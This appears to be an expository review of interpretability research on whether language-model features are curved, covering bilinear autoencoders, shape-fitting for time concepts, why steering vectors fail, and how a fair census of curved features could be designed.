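In the first large search for multidimensional features, Engels and colleagues inspected roughly 2,000 clusters of dictionary directions in Mistral 7B. Only two looked clearly interesting, those for the days of the week and the months. The researchers could not tell why they found so few. They may have failed to interpret other promising clusters, their clustering method may have been too weak, most multidimensional features may have more than two dimensions, or such features may be rare.

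There is some evidence that the search method is weak, since cosine similarity did not clearly pick out even the weekdays when Bhalla and colleagues tried it on Llama 3.1 8B. The search also relied on two-dimensional plots, in which a curve that bends through six dimensions may be hard to recognize. One in a thousand is therefore closer to a lower limit than to an estimate. It is also a share of clusters, many of which may not correspond to a single concept, curved or straight.

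### Counting dimensions with squares

A newer kind of dictionary makes the number of dimensions easier to count. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, replaced the single direction of each latent with a weighted sum of squares:

z = λ_1 (v_1·x)² + λ_2 (v_2·x)² + λ_3 (v_3·x)² + …

The directions v_j are perpendicular, and the number of large weights λ_j shows how many dimensions the latent uses. A flat circle needs two and a sphere needs three.

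In layer 18 of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, five dimensions were enough to capture most latents well. Dooms and colleagues conclude that much of the structure is one-dimensional, with a long tail of more complicated shapes. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), which used an earlier version of the method, also concluded that most concepts are represented linearly.

These counts depend heavily on the training constraints. The researchers had forced each latent to combine only a few directions, and when they removed this limit, most latents used many dimensions. When they changed only the sparsity penalty, individual latents agreed by just 15% to 50% between dictionaries, so a census of latents would give a different list for each dictionary. The spaces that the latents spanned together were more consistent, agreeing by more than 90% for similar penalties.

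A feature can also have several dimensions without being curved. For example, one latent responds to references to the United States, which form separate clumps, including one for each token in "U.S.". Other latents combine directions that may be mostly unrelated. A few look continuous, such as one that places "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol. Dooms and colleagues have not yet tested whether changing any of these latents affects the model's output.

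### Scoring rival shapes

Instead of searching a whole model, one can take a known quantity and test which shape fits it best. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, did this for expressions of time. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a shape and calculate how far apart every two values would be on it. For dates on a circle of radius 1, the distance is d = 2 sin(πδ), where δ is the shorter gap between the dates as a fraction of a year. Dates half a year apart are at distance 2, on opposite sides.
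2. Find coordinates for the values that reproduce these distances.
3. Fit a linear map W from the model's activations to those coordinates.
4. Apply W to activations that were not part of the fit, and measure the remaining error, called stress:

S = Σ (|Wx_i − Wx_j| − d_ij)² / Σ d_ij²

The researchers report −log S, so a higher score means a better fit. They compared seven possible shapes: a circle, a circle with discrete steps, a half circle, a straight line, logarithmic versions of the line and the half circle, and clusters that are all the same distance apart.

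The prompts described three people and asked a question about them, such as who took a bus first. The main tests used Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, all trained to follow instructions. The table gives the results for Llama. The scores for shuffled labels come from a separate test in which the researchers randomly assigned the dates or times to the activations.

| Quantity | Best shape | Score | Evenly spaced line | Shuffled labels |
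|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date in the year | Circle | 2.27 | 1.85 | 1.00 |
| Time of day | Circle | 1.21 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| Date of a 20th-century event | Half circle | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.72 |
| Length of an activity | Logarithmic line | 2.94 | 1.87 | 0.51 |
| How often something happens | Logarithmic line | 3.57 | 1.81 | 0.52 |
| Season of a date | Clusters | 6.85 | 6.31 | 1.00 |
| Part of the day | Clusters | 6.98 | 6.45 | 0.96 |

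The same shapes fitted best in Qwen and Gemma, except that in one of two analyses a half circle fitted Gemma's representation of time of day better than a circle. Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters gave mostly similar results. So even among five quantities that all have a natural order, two were best fitted by a straight line with logarithmic spacing.

Some of these results are much firmer than others. The logarithmic lines scored well above the alternatives, but the circle for time of day scored only slightly better than shuffled labels, with a gap of 0.07 in Qwen. In ordinary cross-validation, the best shape often performed about as well as the next few. Resampling the data 500 times separated them, but enough resampling can make a tiny difference statistically significant without adding any new data.

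A high score for a line also does not rule out a curve. The method fits a linear map, and a linear map can succeed on a curved representation, as it did for Claude's character count.

The shape also depended on the question. For the same sentences about dates, Llama's activations at the end of the prompt formed a circle when the question was about order and clusters when it was about seasons. A count of curved features would therefore have to specify the task and the token as well as the concept.

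To test whether Llama uses these shapes, Tiblias and colleagues added random noise to its activations in the first layer, at the last token of the date or time. Noise in two dimensions of the fitted space lowered accuracy, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This shows that accuracy depends on the information in those two dimensions, but it doesn't show whether the shape matters.

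The second piece of evidence is a correlation of 0.56 between how well the shapes fitted and how accurately three Llama models answered. There was no such correlation across the three main models. Qwen and Gemma did no better than chance on these questions, although their activations formed clear shapes.

### Choosing concepts that are likely to curve

Most evidence that curved features are common comes from concepts that researchers expected to be curved. Weekdays and months are cyclic, and researchers had already seen circles in small networks trained on modular addition. In a section titled "Manifolds are Ubiquitous in LLM Representations", Bhalla and colleagues studied concepts that vary smoothly, such as temperature. Their examples suggest that continuous concepts often form curves, but not that most concepts do. A property such as "this text is a legal contract" has no obvious order,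 so a study of this kind would never include it.

Tiblias and colleagues report recovering more than 60,000 manifolds, but these are repeated fits to a small set of quantities. They also extended the method beyond time to city locations, where a sphere fitted better than a flat map in all three models.

Researchers can also miss curved features when they don't know what shape to look for. They recognize circles and helices, but an unfamiliar shape in five dimensions may look like noise. Gurnee and colleagues found a curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku that represents character count, but their first searches missed it. The curve isn't cyclic, and character count isn't an obvious concept to test.

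### Why steering vectors fail

Steering gives another way to look for departures from linearity, because its failures are easy to count. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied a standard method that starts with questions that have two possible answers, one of which shows a behaviour such as seeking power. For each question, one subtracts the model's activation for the other answer from its activation for the answer that shows the behaviour. The steering vector s is the average of these differences Δ_i:

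s = (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_n)/n

Braun tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 behaviours, using 250 questions to build each vector and 500 others to test it. The vectors worked on average, but on about a third of the test questions they made the intended answer less likely. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

Two geometric measures predicted which behaviours would be hard to steer. One was the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector. The other was how well the two kinds of answer separated along the steering vector:

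d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(variance⁺ + variance⁻))

Both measures correlated significantly with the size of the steering effect and with the share of questions that moved the wrong way.

The lengths of the vectors show how much the individual differences disagree. For the most steerable behaviours, the differences were typically about twice as long as their average, the steering vector. For the least steerable, they were more than four times as long. If all the differences have the same length, their average cosine similarity to the steering vector is 1 divided by this ratio, which is about 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees) for the most steerable behaviours and less than 0.25 (more than 75 degrees) for the least steerable.

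Curvature could cause disagreement like this. On the idealized weekday circle, each step from one day to the next has a length of 0.87, but the seven steps point in evenly spaced directions. Their average is therefore zero, which gives no steering vector for "one day later".

But straight features could produce the same disagreement. A behaviour might involve several directions, and different questions might activate different ones. The differences might also contain a lot of unrelated variation, such as whether the answer was labelled A or B. Braun infers that the hard behaviours have non-linear representations but did not measure curvature. Braun also acknowledges that the findings are correlational.

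Braun's comparison of seven types of training prompt makes it less certain that disagreement between the differences directly causes steering to fail. Adding instructions or examples to the prompts made the differences agree much more closely but did not make steering more reliable. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) also found no clearly superior prompt type. Braun's comparison may have been unfair, though, because it tested every vector on the plain prompt format, which could favour vectors trained on that format.

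Linear classifiers separated the two kinds of answer almost completely, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. However, Braun tested the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations used to fit them. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any 1,000 points, whatever their labels, so this result does not show that linear probes still work where steering fails.

### How far a straight step can go

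The harm that curvature does to steering depends on the length of the step. Suppose a circle of radius R closely matches a curve near some point, and a steering vector of length s points along the curve there. The vector is at right angles to the radius, so by Pythagoras's theorem the new point is √(R² + s²) from the circle's centre. It therefore misses the curve by

√(R² + s²) − R ≈ s²/2R

The approximation is good when s is much smaller than R. If R is 10, a step of length 1 has an error of 0.05, or 5% of its length. A step four times as long has an error 16 times as large, about 0.8, or 20% of its length.

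The idealized weekday circle has a radius of 1, and the arc from Monday to Tuesday is 0.90 long. A straight step of that length from Monday, along the tangent, ends 0.34 outside the circle (the approximation gives 0.40). To stay within 0.1 of the circle, the step must be no longer than about 0.45, or half the arc from Monday to Tuesday.

Steering straight toward a known target works better, because the path ends on the curve and leaves it only in between. The largest error is about s²/8R, where s is the straight-line distance to the target. Between Monday and Tuesday, this is about 0.1. Between Monday and Thursday, the approximation fails and the true error is 0.78. This is consistent with the disorderly results Wurgaft and colleagues got when they steered straight between distant days.

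Moving off the curve can be harmless, since a point slightly outside a circle centred on the origin may just represent a stronger version of the same value. It matters more when it has side effects. In Llama, for example, steering the mean along a straight line also widened the predicted distribution.

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) used artificial data to test how curvature affects steering. They placed two groups of points on a sphere of radius 10/κ, so a higher κ meant a tighter curve, and then mapped the sphere into 512 dimensions. The error of a short step is proportional to κ, by the formula above. Straight and curved steering performed about equally well when κ was below 2, but straight steering became much worse above about 8.

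The results for language models are mixed. The curved method adds products of coordinates to the activation vector, takes a straight step in that larger space, and converts the result back. Across eight behaviours and personality traits in two small models, it did better than straight steering in ten of 16 comparisons, worse in five and equally well in one. It raised the probability of power-seeking answers in Llama-3.2-1B by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 points for straight steering, but was much less effective at making the model rude.

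Even if curved steering works better than linear steering, the feature may not be curved. Curved steering moves different activations in different directions, which would also help if a behaviour consisted of several straight features. Raval and colleagues tried to measure curvature separately by comparing distances along a learned surface with straight-line distances in the coordinates of a second network. But if that network doubled every length, even a flat surface would give a ratio of 2, so the ratio alone is not evidence of curvature.

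In principle, yes-or-no properties are the easiest to steer along a straight line, because there are no intermediate values to pass through. In Tiblias and colleagues' data, six of the seven shapes got exactly the same score when the question was whether a date fell in a warm or a cold month, since two groups of points fit almost any shape. But a single steering vector works only if roughly the same step is right for every input. Braun's behaviours were all two-way choices, and steering still failed on about a third of the questions.

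### A fair census

To count curved features without bias, researchers would first choose concepts without looking at their geometry. They could draw random tokens from ordinary text and have people list the properties that distinguish them. With 300 randomly chosen concepts, the estimated share of curved features would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, if the tests classified each concept correctly.

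Each concept would then need a one-dimensional baseline. A curve can fit data more flexibly than a line, so it should count as better only if it predicts better on new inputs after adjusting for that flexibility, and clearly outperforms the same method run with shuffled labels. Tiblias and colleagues included lines and shuffled labels, but they chose which concepts to test.

The census would also need a causal test that depends on the shape, so adding noise to a subspace is not enough. Researchers could fit the curve with some values left out, move activations to the predicted positions of those values, and check whether the model behaves accordingly. They would have to compare the results with steering in a straight line between the same endpoints. Engels and colleagues intervened only on the circles for days and months, which they had already picked out, so nobody knows how many of the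 other clusters would pass such a test.
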